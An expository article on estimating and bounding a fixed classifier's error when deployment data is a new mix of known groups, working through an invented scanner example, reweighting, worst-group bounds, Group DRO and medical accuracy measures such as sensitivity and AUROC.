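# Bounding a classifier's error when the mix of known groups changes

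## What does it mean for deployment data to be a new mix of known groups?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. It might sort mammograms into "recall" and "no recall", or loan applications into "will repay" and "will default". Its developers estimate its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong, by running it on test cases for which they already have the correct answers, or labels. Its users rarely have labels, and their cases usually differ in some way from the test cases. A hospital may see older patients than the hospitals that supplied the test data, or use different scanners. If the classifier does worse on older patients, or on one make of scanner, its error rate at that hospital will differ from the developers' estimate.

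In the simplest version of this problem, the new population contains the same groups as the old one but in different proportions. Researchers call this subpopulation shift. The test data already provide an error rate for each group, so the user only needs to find out how common each group is in the new population.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography system on the scans of 115,973 women screened in Britain, most of them from 2015 and 2016. The system recommended recalling 6.3% of women scanned on an older Hologic machine for further tests, and 10.9% of those scanned on a newer Hologic model. Only 4,692 cases came from the newer model, against 77,840 from the older one. In late 2023 the team ran the system silently at two London services, with a decision threshold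 chosen on the old data. It recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team attributed this partly to the change of machines, and partly to changes in the readers' habits and in the women attending. They monitored the recall rate, which is not an error rate, because they could not yet measure errors; in the earlier study, they had needed 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer.

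The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, raised the general problem in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025). Changes in patient demographics, among other things, can degrade a device's performance after release, and the usual static benchmarks are not designed to predict this.

### The task, and why it needs an assumption

Chen, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *MANDOLINE*, start with a fixed classifier, labelled cases from one population (the source), and unlabelled cases from the population where the classifier will be used (the target). The classifier is fixed in that nobody retrains or adjusts it between the two. The aim is to know the target error, the share of target cases that the classifier gets wrong, before any target labels arrive. Those labels may never arrive. For example, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021), in *Transporting a prediction model for use in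 a new target population*, mention outcomes that only a specialised assessment can establish, and patients whose follow-up is incomplete.

The task is hopeless without some assumption about how source and target resemble each other, as *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) both point out. Suppose two target populations have exactly the same inputs, but the classifier is right on every input in one and wrong on every input in the other. The unlabelled data would be identical in both. Labelled source data help only if something about the source is also true of the target.

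### Groups, and an example with three scanners

Here the training and deployment data share a fixed list of groups, and each case belongs to exactly one of them. The groups could be age bands, hospitals or scanner types. A user who cares about both age and scanner can cross them, so that three age bands and three scanners make nine groups. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of training methods, also allows groups that depend on the label, such as "cancer, scanner A". A user can count such groups in labelled training data, but not directly in unlabelled deployment data. The groups that matter for predicting target error are therefore those that a user can identify without knowing the label.

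For a group g, the source proportion p_g is the share of source cases in g, and the target proportion q_g is the share of target cases in g. The group error rate e_g is the share of the group's cases that the classifier gets wrong, measured on source data.

In an invented example, a classifier reads scans from three types of scanner, A, B and C, and its developers test it on 10,000 labelled source cases. A hospital network then wants to use the classifier, and it has the same three types of scanner in a different mix.

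| Scanner | Source cases | Errors | Group error rate | Source proportion | Target proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 280 | 4% | 70% | 40% |
| B | 2,500 | 200 | 8% | 25% | 35% |
| C | 500 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| All | 10,000 | 580 | 5.8% | 100% | 100% |

The developers would probably advertise the 5.8% figure, which is fair for a place where 70% of scans come from scanner A. In the hospital network, 25% of scans come from scanner C instead of 5%, and the classifier does worst on those. The network has no labels, but it knows which machine took each scan.

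Scanner type matters in this example only because the error rate depends on it. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such a variable a "prediction error modifier". If the classifier had erred on 5.8% of scans from each of the three machines, changing the mix of machines could not have changed its overall error.

### What has to stay the same

The usual assumption is that the cases and labels within each group have the same distribution in source and target. In symbols, with x for the input and y for the label,

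P_source(x, y | g) = P_target(x, y | g) for every group g,

while p_g and q_g may differ. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, describe this as a draw in two steps. Chance first picks a group, and then picks a case from that group's own distribution. Only the odds in the first step change between source and target. Their example is a survey of a city's pupils in which some schools take part more readily than others, but each school's participants are a random sample of its pupils. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, make the same assumption for a health-risk model whose training data come from academic medical centres, where a minority group supplies 10% of cases, and whose users serve a region where it supplies 30%.

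The vocabulary is not settled. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, call a new mix of known groups "subpopulation shift". *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) calls it "demographic shift". Cheng and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" more loosely. They also let the share of sick people within an age group change, and hold fixed only the symptoms that sick and healthy people of that age show.

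Taken literally, the assumption is strong. The women scanned on scanner C in the hospital network must match the source women scanned on that type of machine in their spread of ages and breast densities, in how often they have cancer, and in how radiographers position them.

A user can bound the target error under a much weaker assumption, that each group's error rate is the same in the target as in the source. An upper bound still holds if some of these rates fall. The full assumption implies the weaker one because whether the classifier errs on a case depends only on the input and the label. But the weaker assumption can hold when the full one fails. Suppose that on scanner B the classifier errs on 8% of the scans that show cancer and 8% of those that do not. If cancer were twice as common among the target women scanned on B, the full assumption would fail, but the group's error rate would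 still be 8% as long as those two rates stayed the same.

The weaker condition concerns only one classifier and one way of counting errors, whereas the full assumption, where it holds, covers every classifier and every kind of error. In the same example, overall error on scanner B has not changed, but twice as many women per thousand now have a cancer that the classifier misses, so the condition fails for a user who counts only missed cancers. It could also fail for a retrained classifier, which might err on 5% of the cancers and 9% of the healthy scans. Its error rate on B would then change with the frequency of cancer.

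The error itself has to carry over from one population to the other, and no weaker condition is enough. For predictions of a numerical outcome scored by squared error, Steingrimsson and colleagues show that it is not enough for the average outcome at each input to be the same in both populations. Squared error also depends on how widely outcomes scatter around that average, and the scatter can change while the average stays the same.

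Both forms of the assumption also require the labelled source cases to fairly represent their group, and often they do not. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study settings in which an earlier decision determines who gets a label. For example, a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it made the loan. Similarly, if the labelled scans from scanner C came only from women whom a doctor had already sent for further tests, the 20% would describe those women but perhaps not the rest. The mammography study had a mild form of this problem. To be sure that its "healthy" women were healthy, Kelly and colleagues excluded those with no later negative screen, and they acknowledge that this may have removed some underserved women who could not attend regularly.

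### Every target group must occur in the source

If a fourth scanner, D, supplied 10% of the target scans and none of the source scans, the test data couldn't be used to estimate the classifier's error rate on D's scans. The classifier might get all of them right or all of them wrong, so ten percentage points of the target error would be undetermined. A group that occurs only in the source causes no such problem, because it has zero weight in the target error.

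Statisticians call this requirement positivity or overlap. Bhattacharyya and Barber's method needs it because each source case gets a weight proportional to q_g/p_g, which is 25%/5% = 5 for scanner C and undefined when p_g is zero. Authors disagree on whether to include shifts that bring in new groups. Yang and colleagues count them among the basic types of subpopulation shift, under the name "attribute generalization". *Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025), which deals with several data sources whose weights change over time, excludes them by definition.

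Overlap is much easier to satisfy for groups than for raw inputs. Methods that compare whole images need every kind of target image to occur in the source. If the groups are three scanner types, only the scanner types in the target need to occur in the source. Chen and colleagues give a small example in which a feature unrelated to the errors takes entirely different values in source and target. Weighting on all the features then fails completely, while weighting on only the relevant one works.

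### Covariate shift and label shift

This assumption is easy to confuse with covariate shift, a better-known assumption under which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that links input to label, P(y | x), stays fixed. If the group is part of the input, a pure change of group mix is a special case of covariate shift, as Bhattacharyya and Barber note. But covariate shift also allows changes within a group. For instance, the scans from scanner B may become harder to read, which would raise e_B. And if the classifier sees the image without knowing which scanner took it, a change of mix need not be covariate shift. Suppose near-identical images come from A and C, but cancer is more common among the women scanned on C. As C's share grows, such an image becomes more likely to show cancer, so P(y | x) changes even though nothing has changed within either group.

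Under label shift, the groups are the classes themselves. Their proportions change, but the cases within each class look the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* uses diagnosis as its motivating example, in which flu may become more common among people with a cough while its symptoms stay the same. The user cannot count how many target cases belong to each class because the target data has no labels.

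Ulichney and Coston observe that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption directly on the data available before deployment. Nor can anyone use that data to test directly whether each group's error rate stays the same. A hospital can compare its own scans from scanner C with the source scans from scanner C, but it cannot compare the errors until it has labels for its own scans.

### Standardised death rates and weighted polls

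The idea predates machine learning. In December 1843 Edwin Chadwick proposed to the Statistical Society of London comparing the health of districts by the average age at which their inhabitants died. Four weeks later an actuary named Neison replied that no two districts had the same distribution of ages, so a district full of young families would seem unhealthy merely because few old people lived there. He recalculated the figures as if each district had the age distribution of London. Keiding and Clayton (2014) describe this exchange in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* and identify Neison's method as direct standardisation, which applies the death rate at each age in one population to the age distribution of another. The hospital network needs the same calculation, with scanner types in place of age bands and classifier errors in place of deaths.

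Nineteenth-century statisticians also found that the choice of groups can change the conclusion. In 1882 the Danish economist Harald Westergaard compared 341 deaths among doctors with the number expected from the death rates of the general male population. National rates for each age group gave 301 expected deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors looked rather healthy.

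Pollsters use a similar method called poststratification. They divide the population into cells, for example by age, sex and region, average the answers in each cell, and weight each average by the cell's known size in the population. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (2007) states the assumption behind this method, which is that the respondents in each cell are a simple random sample of that cell. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) calls the method "no silver bullet" because it depends on that assumption and on good figures for the size of each cell. Chen and colleagues say that polling and epidemiology inspired their own method.

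Neison's use of the calculation was safer in that no later count of deaths could contradict his adjusted figures, since no district actually had London's ages. The hospital network's target is a real population, so the network's prediction may eventually be checked against labels and could prove wrong.

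## How do group error rates and group proportions determine the target error?

To apply Neison's calculation to its scanners, the hospital network can start with a scan picked at random from its own cases. The chance that the classifier gets it wrong is the chance that it comes from scanner A and is wrong, plus the same for B and for C. This is the law of total probability:

target error = sum over g of q_g × P_target(error | g).

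The equation holds for any target population, whatever has changed. But the network doesn't know P_target(error | g), its own error rate on each scanner. If the group error rates are the same as in the source, it can use e_g instead, and the result is the reweighted error:

sum over g of q_g e_g = 0.40 × 4% + 0.35 × 8% + 0.25 × 20% = 9.4%.

The classifier should therefore get 9.4% of the network's scans wrong, although its developers advertise an error rate of 5.8%. Scanner C would produce a quarter of the scans, but more than half of the errors would be on those scans.

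### Weighting each case

Another way to reach this number is to give each labelled source case a weight of q_g/p_g and count the errors again.

| Scanner | Errors in the source | Weight q_g/p_g | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 | 160 |
| B | 200 | 0.35/0.25 = 1.4 | 280 |
| C | 100 | 0.25/0.05 = 5 | 500 |
| All | 580 | | 940 |

Dividing 940 by the 10,000 cases gives 9.4% again. The two methods always agree as long as p_g is group g's actual share of the test set. In a test set of n cases, group g then contributes n × p_g × e_g errors, and multiplying by the weight turns this into n × q_g × e_g. If the developers had planned for 6% of scans to come from scanner C but got 5%, weights based on the planned figure would give a slightly different answer.

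Hsu (2023), in *Balanced error rate*, proves the result for two groups that are equally common in the target, though one is much rarer in the source. Most of his proof needs no assumption about the target and shows that the weighted error estimates the simple average of the two groups' source error rates. He assumes only in the last step that the cases within each group are distributed the same way in the target as in the source, which makes this average equal to the target error. Without that assumption, the 9.4% still estimates the error rate for a hypothetical population of source scans mixed in the network's proportions, but not necessarily the error rate for the network's real scans.

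### How far a new mix can move the error

Subtracting the source error from the reweighted error gives the change:

change in error = sum over g of (q_g − p_g) e_g.

For the network, this is −0.30 × 4% + 0.10 × 8% + 0.20 × 20% = −1.2 + 0.8 + 4.0 = 3.6 percentage points.

Both sets of proportions add up to 1, so any share that one group loses goes to others. Here scanner A loses 30 points of share, of which 10 go to B and 20 to C. The amount that moves, 0.30, is the total variation distance between the two mixes, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their group proportions. This share moves from a group with a 4% error rate to groups whose error rates average 16%, with C weighted twice as heavily as B because it gains twice as much share. The error therefore rises by 0.30 × (16 − 4) = 3.6 percentage points.

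An average of group error rates can't be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. The difference between the two averages is thus at most e_max − e_min, and

|change in error| ≤ total variation distance × (e_max − e_min).

For the network, the bound is 0.30 × 16 = 4.8 points, and the actual rise was 3.6 points. The rise would have equaled the bound if all 30 points had moved from group A to group C.

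Kim and colleagues prove this bound in their Proposition A.1 for the average of any loss, not only for errors. They also show that the change in average loss exactly equals the total variation distance times the range of the group losses times an "alignment factor" between −1 and 1. The factor is positive when the mix moves towards groups with higher losses. In the scanner example it is 12/16 = 0.75. With only two groups, any share that one loses goes to the other, so the factor is 1 or −1 and the bound is exact. In Asiaee and Aryan's health-risk example, the minority group grows from 10% to 30% of cases, so a fixed model's error would change by exactly a fifth of the gap between the two groups' error rates.

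The bound is useful when only the size of the shift is known, since someone who knows all the proportions can calculate the change directly. For instance, the developers could tell customers that if their mix is within a distance of 0.10 of the test mix, the error will be at most 1.6 points higher than advertised. The bound is loose for very large shifts. It would allow an error of 21% at a hospital that uses only scanner C, although no mix of these scanners can have an error above the worst group's 20%.

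### When a new mix does no harm

If all groups have the same error rate, the range is zero and changing the mix does not affect the overall error. A shift towards easier groups lowers the error. For example, a hospital with 80% of its scans from A, 20% from B and none from C could expect an error of 4.8%, one percentage point below the advertised figure.

Changes in group proportions can also cancel out. With 82% of scans from A, 9% from B and 9% from C, the share of C, the worst scanner, has nearly doubled, but the error is still 5.8% because most of B's lost share has gone to A. The total variation distance is 0.16, and the bound allows for a change of up to 2.6 points. A user therefore cannot tell whether the classifier will do worse from a measure of how different two populations look alone.

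There is some reason to expect harmful shifts, because the range of group error rates can depend on the mix in the training data. Kim and colleagues analyse a case in which a feature agrees with the label in one group and contradicts it in the other. They prove that when training minimises the average loss, increasing the first group's share of the training data never reduces the amount by which the second group's loss exceeds the first's. They also ran a simulation with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, in which two of four groups supplied 90% of the training data. On test data with all four groups equally common, accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% in the worst one. A group that is rare in the training data may therefore have a high error rate, and its share can be much larger in the target data.

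### A group that the source lacks

A fourth scanner, D, supplies 10% of the target scans but none of the source scans, so the classifier's error rate on D is unknown. If the other three keep their relative mix, A, B and C supply 36%, 31.5% and 22.5% of the target scans, and their errors make up 0.9 × 9.4% = 8.5% of all target scans. The target error therefore lies between 8.5% and 18.5%, and the only safe upper bound counts every scan from D as an error. More labelled scans from A, B and C would not narrow this range.

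Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, take much the same approach to estimating the average effect of a medical treatment when some kinds of patients always or never receive it, leaving nobody to compare them with. Researchers commonly drop such patients and report the average effect for everyone else, which is a different quantity. Susmann and colleagues keep these patients, estimating the effect where a comparison exists and assuming the best and worst possible outcomes where it doesn't. If outcomes run from 0 to 1, the resulting interval is as wide as the share of patients who lack a comparison.

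They also let the user treat patients who very rarely get the treatment as if they never get it. This widens the worst-case part of the interval but makes the estimate for the remaining patients more precise. A network with only a handful of labelled scans from scanner C could similarly treat C as a missing group, but C accounts for a quarter of all scans, so this would loosen the bound considerably. Even without a scanner D, the bound would be 29.4%.

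A classifier is very unlikely to get every scan from a new machine wrong. If the network has good reason to think that the error rate on D is at most 40%, because the machine closely resembles C, the bound drops to 12.5%. But this lower bound relies on the network's judgement about D, which the test data cannot support.

The network could also have radiologists read scanner D's scans without the classifier. The classifier would then read 90% of all scans, with an expected error of 9.4% on those. Both numbers matter because a system can meet a guarantee about the answers it gives by giving hardly any, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certify or Refuse*. They study guarantees that also require the system to answer a minimum share of target cases. Their method issued no guarantee when they tried it on a question-answering system moved to a new kind of text.

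### Other measures that are averages over cases

The error rate is an average over cases, each counted as 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right. Reweighting works for any measure that assigns each case a number and averages those numbers. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) call such measures decomposable in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. One example is an average that weights mistakes by severity, so that a missed cancer might count fifty times as much as a needless recall. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, list two more for classifiers that output probabilities: the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, and log loss, which gives more weight to confident mistakes.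 The range-times-distance bound applies to all of these, with the group averages of the measure in place of the group error rates.

Several of the measures that doctors use most are not averages over all cases.

### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases, such as women with cancer, that a test detects. Since it is an average over positive cases only, each group counts according to its share of the positive cases, which depends on prevalence. If v_g is the prevalence in group g and s_g the sensitivity there,

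target sensitivity = (sum over g of q_g v_g s_g) / (sum over g of q_g v_g).

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, give real figures for the cervical smear test. All 1,781 women in their study had a smear. They also had a colposcopy, and a biopsy if the colposcopy showed anything abnormal, to establish whether they had cancer or precancerous changes. Some had come for routine screening, and others because an earlier smear was abnormal.

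| Group | Women | With disease | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 1,320 | 70 | 5.3% | 70% | 94% |
| Earlier abnormal smear | 461 | 285 | 61.8% | 93% | 60% |

The sensitivity for all the women together is 88%. This is close to the smaller group's sensitivity because that group had 80% of the disease cases.

If 90% of the women at a clinic came for routine screening and 10% came because of an earlier abnormal smear, then of 1,000 women, about 48 in the first group and 62 in the second would have the disease. The test would detect 70% of the 48 and 93% of the 62, or about 91 of 110 in all, which is a sensitivity of 83%. Weighting the two sensitivities by 90% and 10% would give 72%, which is about 11 percentage points too low.

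The clinic's unlabelled data contain the proportions of the two groups but not the prevalence in each. To predict its sensitivity, the clinic has to assume that prevalence within each group is the same as in the study, or find figures elsewhere. It can predict the number of missed cases per thousand women examined without a separate figure for prevalence, because that number is an average over all women. In the study, 16 cases per thousand were missed in the routine group and 43 in the other, so the clinic can expect 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 43, or about 19, compared with 23 in the study as a whole. The clinic would have a lower sensitivity than the study but miss fewer cases per thousand women, because a smaller share of its women have the disease.

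Medical researchers call such variation between populations the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) write in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a population where the disease is rarer than in the one its developers used. Specificity is the share of negative cases the test correctly clears, so it depends on each group's share of the negative cases. Specificity would rise from 90% to 93% at the imagined clinic, which fits the pattern. According to *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, doctors widely recognise that predictive values depend on prevalence, but often overlook that sensitivity depends on which patients take the test.

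### Positive predictive value

The positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct. It is a ratio of two weighted sums:

The classifier's precision on the target population is (sum over g of q_g × share of g's cases that are true positives) / (sum over g of q_g × share of g's cases with a positive result), where q_g is group g's proportion of that population.

At the clinic, the test would give about 91 true positives and 66 false positives per thousand women, so its predictive value would be 58%, compared with 68% in the study. Within the two groups, the predictive value was about 40% and 79%. Weighting these values by the groups' proportions at the clinic gives 43%, which is also wrong, because women with an earlier abnormal smear are a tenth of the clinic's patients but receive almost half of its positive results. The clinic can count its positive results without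 labels, so it only has to predict the number of true positives.

### AUROC

Many classifiers give each case a score, and the user then chooses a threshold. Researchers often summarise such a classifier by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) distinguishes AUROC from measures calculated for a single case, because AUROC requires a pair of cases.

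The two cases in a pair may come from different groups, and no group's own AUROC covers such pairs. Sudjianto and Liu give an example with six cases in two groups. The AUROC is 1.0 in one group and 0.5 in the other. Each group contains two of the nine pairs, so the weighted average is 0.75. But the overall AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89, because the classifier ranks all five cross-group pairs correctly.

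The correct formula sums over pairs of groups:

AUROC = sum over g and h of a_g × b_h × AUROC_gh,

where a_g is group g's share of the positive cases, b_h is group h's share of the negative cases, and AUROC_gh compares positives from g with negatives from h. Sudjianto and Liu present this as the first formal decomposition of its kind, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) had already printed the version for two groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, use it to study what shared medical-image data reveal about patients, and warn that an overall AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance, can hide real discrimination within groups.

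A mix of groups can have a worse AUROC than any group in it, because AUROC also depends on how the classifier ranks pairs of scans from different groups. Suppose the classifier ranks the scans from each of two scanners perfectly, but gives every scan from the second a higher score than any scan from the first. Each scanner then has an AUROC of 1. If each supplies half of the cancers and half of the healthy scans, a quarter of all cancer-healthy pairs consist of a cancer from the first scanner and a healthy scan from the second. The classifier ranks all of these pairs wrongly, so the overall AUROC is 0.75. The worst group's AUROC is therefore not a lower limit on the overall AUROC, although the worst group's error rate is an upper limit on the overall error rate.

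*Estimating the area under the ROC curve when transporting a prediction model* (Li, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2023) develops estimators for the AUROC in a target population, because the source AUROC is misleading when characteristics linked to performance are distributed differently in the target. If the groups are known, and scores and labels within each group are distributed as in the source, a user can put the target shares into the formula above. For three scanners, this requires nine comparisons instead of three error rates. The user also needs the prevalence for each scanner and the original scores, which published test results seldom include.

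## What can be guaranteed when the target proportions are unknown?

The hospital network could calculate its expected error of 9.4% because it knew which machine took each scan. The classifier's developers may want to state an error rate that holds for every customer, including hospitals that have not counted their scans or that will replace their machines next year. The developers know the error rates for the three groups (4%, 8% and 20%) but not the proportions needed to weight them.

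### The worst group's error rate as a bound

If group error rates are the same in the target as in the source, the target error cannot exceed the worst-group error, which is the largest group error rate. To prove this, write e_max for the worst-group error and put it in place of every e_g in the reweighted error. No term gets smaller, and the target proportions add up to 1, so

sum over g of q_g e_g ≤ sum over g of q_g e_max = e_max.

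The developers can therefore promise an error of at most 20% to any hospital that uses only these three types of scanner. The gap between the promise and the actual error is

e_max − sum over g of q_g e_g = sum over g of q_g (e_max − e_g).

No term on the right is negative, so the gap is zero only if every group with a lower error rate has a proportion of zero, which here means a hospital with only scanner C. For the network, the gap is 0.40 × 16 + 0.35 × 12 = 10.6 percentage points. But without any information about the proportions, it would not be safe to promise an error rate below 20%, because some customer might have only scanner C.

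The bound requires weaker assumptions than the reweighted error. It still holds if the group error rates change, as long as none ends up above 20%, so the rate on scanner A could rise from 4% to 15%. It also doesn't require counting the target examples in each group, so the groups may depend on the label, as in "cancer, scanner A". The bound does not cover a scanner that is missing from the source data.

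### Group DRO

The worst-group error became prominent in machine learning largely through Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), a training method that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, where loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Distributionally robust optimisation considers a set of possible target distributions and looks for the model whose highest average loss on any of them is lowest. If that set contains every distribution within some statistical distance of the training data, training may optimise the model for implausible targets. Sagawa and colleagues therefore used only mixtures of known groups, a setting they credit to Hu and others (2018) and Oren and others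 (2019).

The average loss is a linear function of the group proportions, so it is highest at a corner of the set of possible mixes, where one group has all the cases. The training objective is then to choose the model that minimises

max over g of (average loss in group g).

In one experiment, a network classified celebrities' hair as blond or dark, and the groups were the four combinations of hair colour and gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. After ordinary training, the network was right on 94.8% of test images but on only 41.1% of those in its worst group. If the target mix was unknown, the only guarantee was therefore that the error would be at most 58.9%, although it was 5.2% on the test mix. Group DRO with a short training run raised accuracy in the worst group to 88.3%, which lowered the bound to 11.7%, but overall accuracy fell to 91.8%.

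Group DRO helped only when a short run or a strong penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting the training images perfectly. With the strong penalty, accuracy in the worst group was 86.7%. Without either, the network fitted nearly every training image, so there was almost no loss left to reduce in any group. The network given ordinary training was right on 99.9% of the training images even in its worst group. A bound calculated from those images would have been 0.1%, so the group error rates have to come from cases that the developers did not use for training.

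Researchers now often judge training methods by worst-group accuracy, which is one minus the worst-group error. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) justify this in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* by the same bound, noting that worst-group accuracy is a lower limit on overall accuracy under any subpopulation shift.

### How loose the bound can be

In the TabPFN simulation by Kim and colleagues, the bound was about twice the actual error. The worst of the four groups had an error of about 69%, which set the bound. The groups were equally common in the test data, so the overall error was the average of the four group errors, about 34%. The other three groups had an average error of about 22%.

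The bound is much tighter when group error rates are similar. On census data from Massachusetts, where the task was to predict income, TabPFN's accuracy averaged 83% across groups and was 77% in the worst one. On a set of credit card customers who might default, the figures were 65% and 31%. (Both pairs are averages over several ways of dividing people into groups.)

The bound also depends on the choice of groups. If the developers split scanner C's scans by age band, at least one band must have an error rate of 20% or more, so the worst-group error cannot fall and may well rise. If every case were its own group, the bound would be 100% for any classifier that makes at least one mistake.

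### Limits on the proportions

A hospital that does not know its exact mix often knows something about it. Suppose its purchasing records show that scanner C takes at most 30% of its scans and scanner B at most 50%. The highest error consistent with these limits is the solution to a small linear programme, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear:

maximise sum over g of q_g e_g, where the q_g add up to 1 and each q_g lies between 0 and its limit.

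The solution is to fill the worst group to its limit, then the next worst, and so on until the proportions add up to 1. Any other mix leaves room in some group while a group with a lower error rate holds cases, and moving cases from the second to the first would raise the error. Here C gets 30%, B gets 50% and A gets the remaining 20%, so the bound is

0.30 × 20% + 0.50 × 8% + 0.20 × 4% = 10.8%.

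This is little more than half the worst-group error. The hospital can also use the calculation to see which limit to check most carefully. Raising C's limit by one percentage point would shift that point from A to C and raise the bound by 0.16 points. Raising B's limit by the same amount would raise the bound by only 0.04 points.

Other kinds of knowledge can be added as constraints. If the hospital knows only that it uses B at least as much as C, the worst mix is half B and half C, with an error of 14%. Filling groups in order no longer works for such constraints, but standard software solves the problem quickly. Limits can also be set by allowing a margin for error around estimated proportions.

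The developers have no purchasing records for future customers, but they could limit their promise to hospitals where no group's share is more than, say, five times its share of the test data. Scanner C can then supply at most 25% of the scans. The limits for A and B are above 100%, so they have no effect. In the worst case B supplies the other 75%, and the bound is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 8% = 11%. The promise covers the hospital network, where C's share is exactly five times its test share.

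| Largest growth allowed for any group | Worst mix (A / B / C) | Bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% / 25% / 5% | 5.8% |
| Twofold | 40% / 50% / 10% | 7.6% |
| Fivefold | 0% / 75% / 25% | 11% |
| Tenfold | 0% / 50% / 50% | 14% |
| Twentyfold | 0% / 0% / 100% | 20% |

### Many or continuous attributes

No group's share grows more than fivefold exactly when the target has the same mix of groups as some fifth of the source cases. The worst such fifth consists of all 500 scans from C and 1,500 of those from B. At the groups' error rates, these 2,000 scans contain 100 + 120 = 220 errors, or 11%.

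In this form, the bound no longer needs a list of groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, let the user choose any set of attributes Z, which may be numerous or continuous, such as age, breast density and year of manufacture. Let μ(z) be the average error among source cases with attributes z. A subpopulation has share at least α if the source is a mixture in which that subpopulation has a weight of α or more. The worst-case subpopulation error W_α is the highest average of μ(Z) over all such subpopulations. W_α bounds the error on any target in which no combination of attributes is more than 1/α times as common as in the source, provided μ is the same in both.

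To calculate W_α, sort the source by μ from highest to lowest and average over the first α of it:

W_α = (1/α) × the integral from 0 to α of the (1 − t)-quantile of μ(Z) dt.

Financial analysts use the same tail average, under the name conditional value-at-risk, to describe a portfolio's worst losses. An equivalent formula is

W_α = minimum over η of { η + (1/α) × average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) },

where the best η is the value of μ at which the worst α of cases begins. For the scanners and α = 20%, this cutoff is 8%, and the formula gives 8% + (0.05 × 12%)/0.20 = 11%, as before.

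The bound depends heavily on what Z includes. The most cautious choice is to include the whole input and the label in Z. Each case then counts as either right or wrong, and the worst fifth of the source contains every error the classifier made. In the scanner example, the bound would be 5.8%/20% = 29% instead of 11%.

### Estimating the worst-case error

With three scanners, the developers can read μ off a table. With continuous attributes, few source cases have exactly the same Z, and the data show only whether the classifier was right on each one. Li and colleagues therefore estimate W_α in two stages:

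1. On one part of the labelled data, fit a model that predicts the classifier's loss from Z.
2. On the rest, use the model's predictions to find the worst α of cases and average the predicted losses there. Then add a correction, which is the average difference between actual and predicted loss among those same cases.

They repeat this with the parts swapped and average the results. The correction makes the estimate much less sensitive to errors in the first model. The estimate's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of cases, even if the first model improves more slowly.

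The estimate still tends to be too low if the first model is poor. Apart from sampling error, it is the average actual loss among the cases this model ranks as worst. Those cases are only one subpopulation of share α, and another of the same share may have a higher loss. This is dangerous when the estimate is used as an upper bound, because the true worst-case loss may exceed it. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in one experiment, where their fitted models consistently underestimated the most extreme losses.

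A user who cannot decide on α can choose the highest acceptable error and find α*, the smallest share for which W_α stays within it. Li and colleagues call this a certificate of robustness, and a lower α* is better. If the scanner classifier's developers accept an error of up to 10%, α* is 30%, because the worst 30% of the source consists of all cases from scanners B and C, with 300 errors in 3,000 cases. The certificate then guarantees an expected error of at most 10% for every target in which no scanner's share grows more than 3.3-fold. Targets outside this limit can also have an acceptable error; for example, the network's share of scanner C grew fivefold, but its expected error is below 10%.

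In their main experiment, Li and colleagues compared four neural networks that classify satellite images into 62 types of land use. All four were right on about 60% of images from before 2014. One was built on CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The researchers rescaled this network's outputs so that its average loss was no better than that of the others. A different network had the lowest average loss on the older images, but the CLIP network had a much lower estimated worst-case loss across subpopulations defined by location, year, cloud cover and type of land use. The CLIP network also did best on images from 2016 to 2018.

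| Network | Accuracy, older images | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, robust training | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

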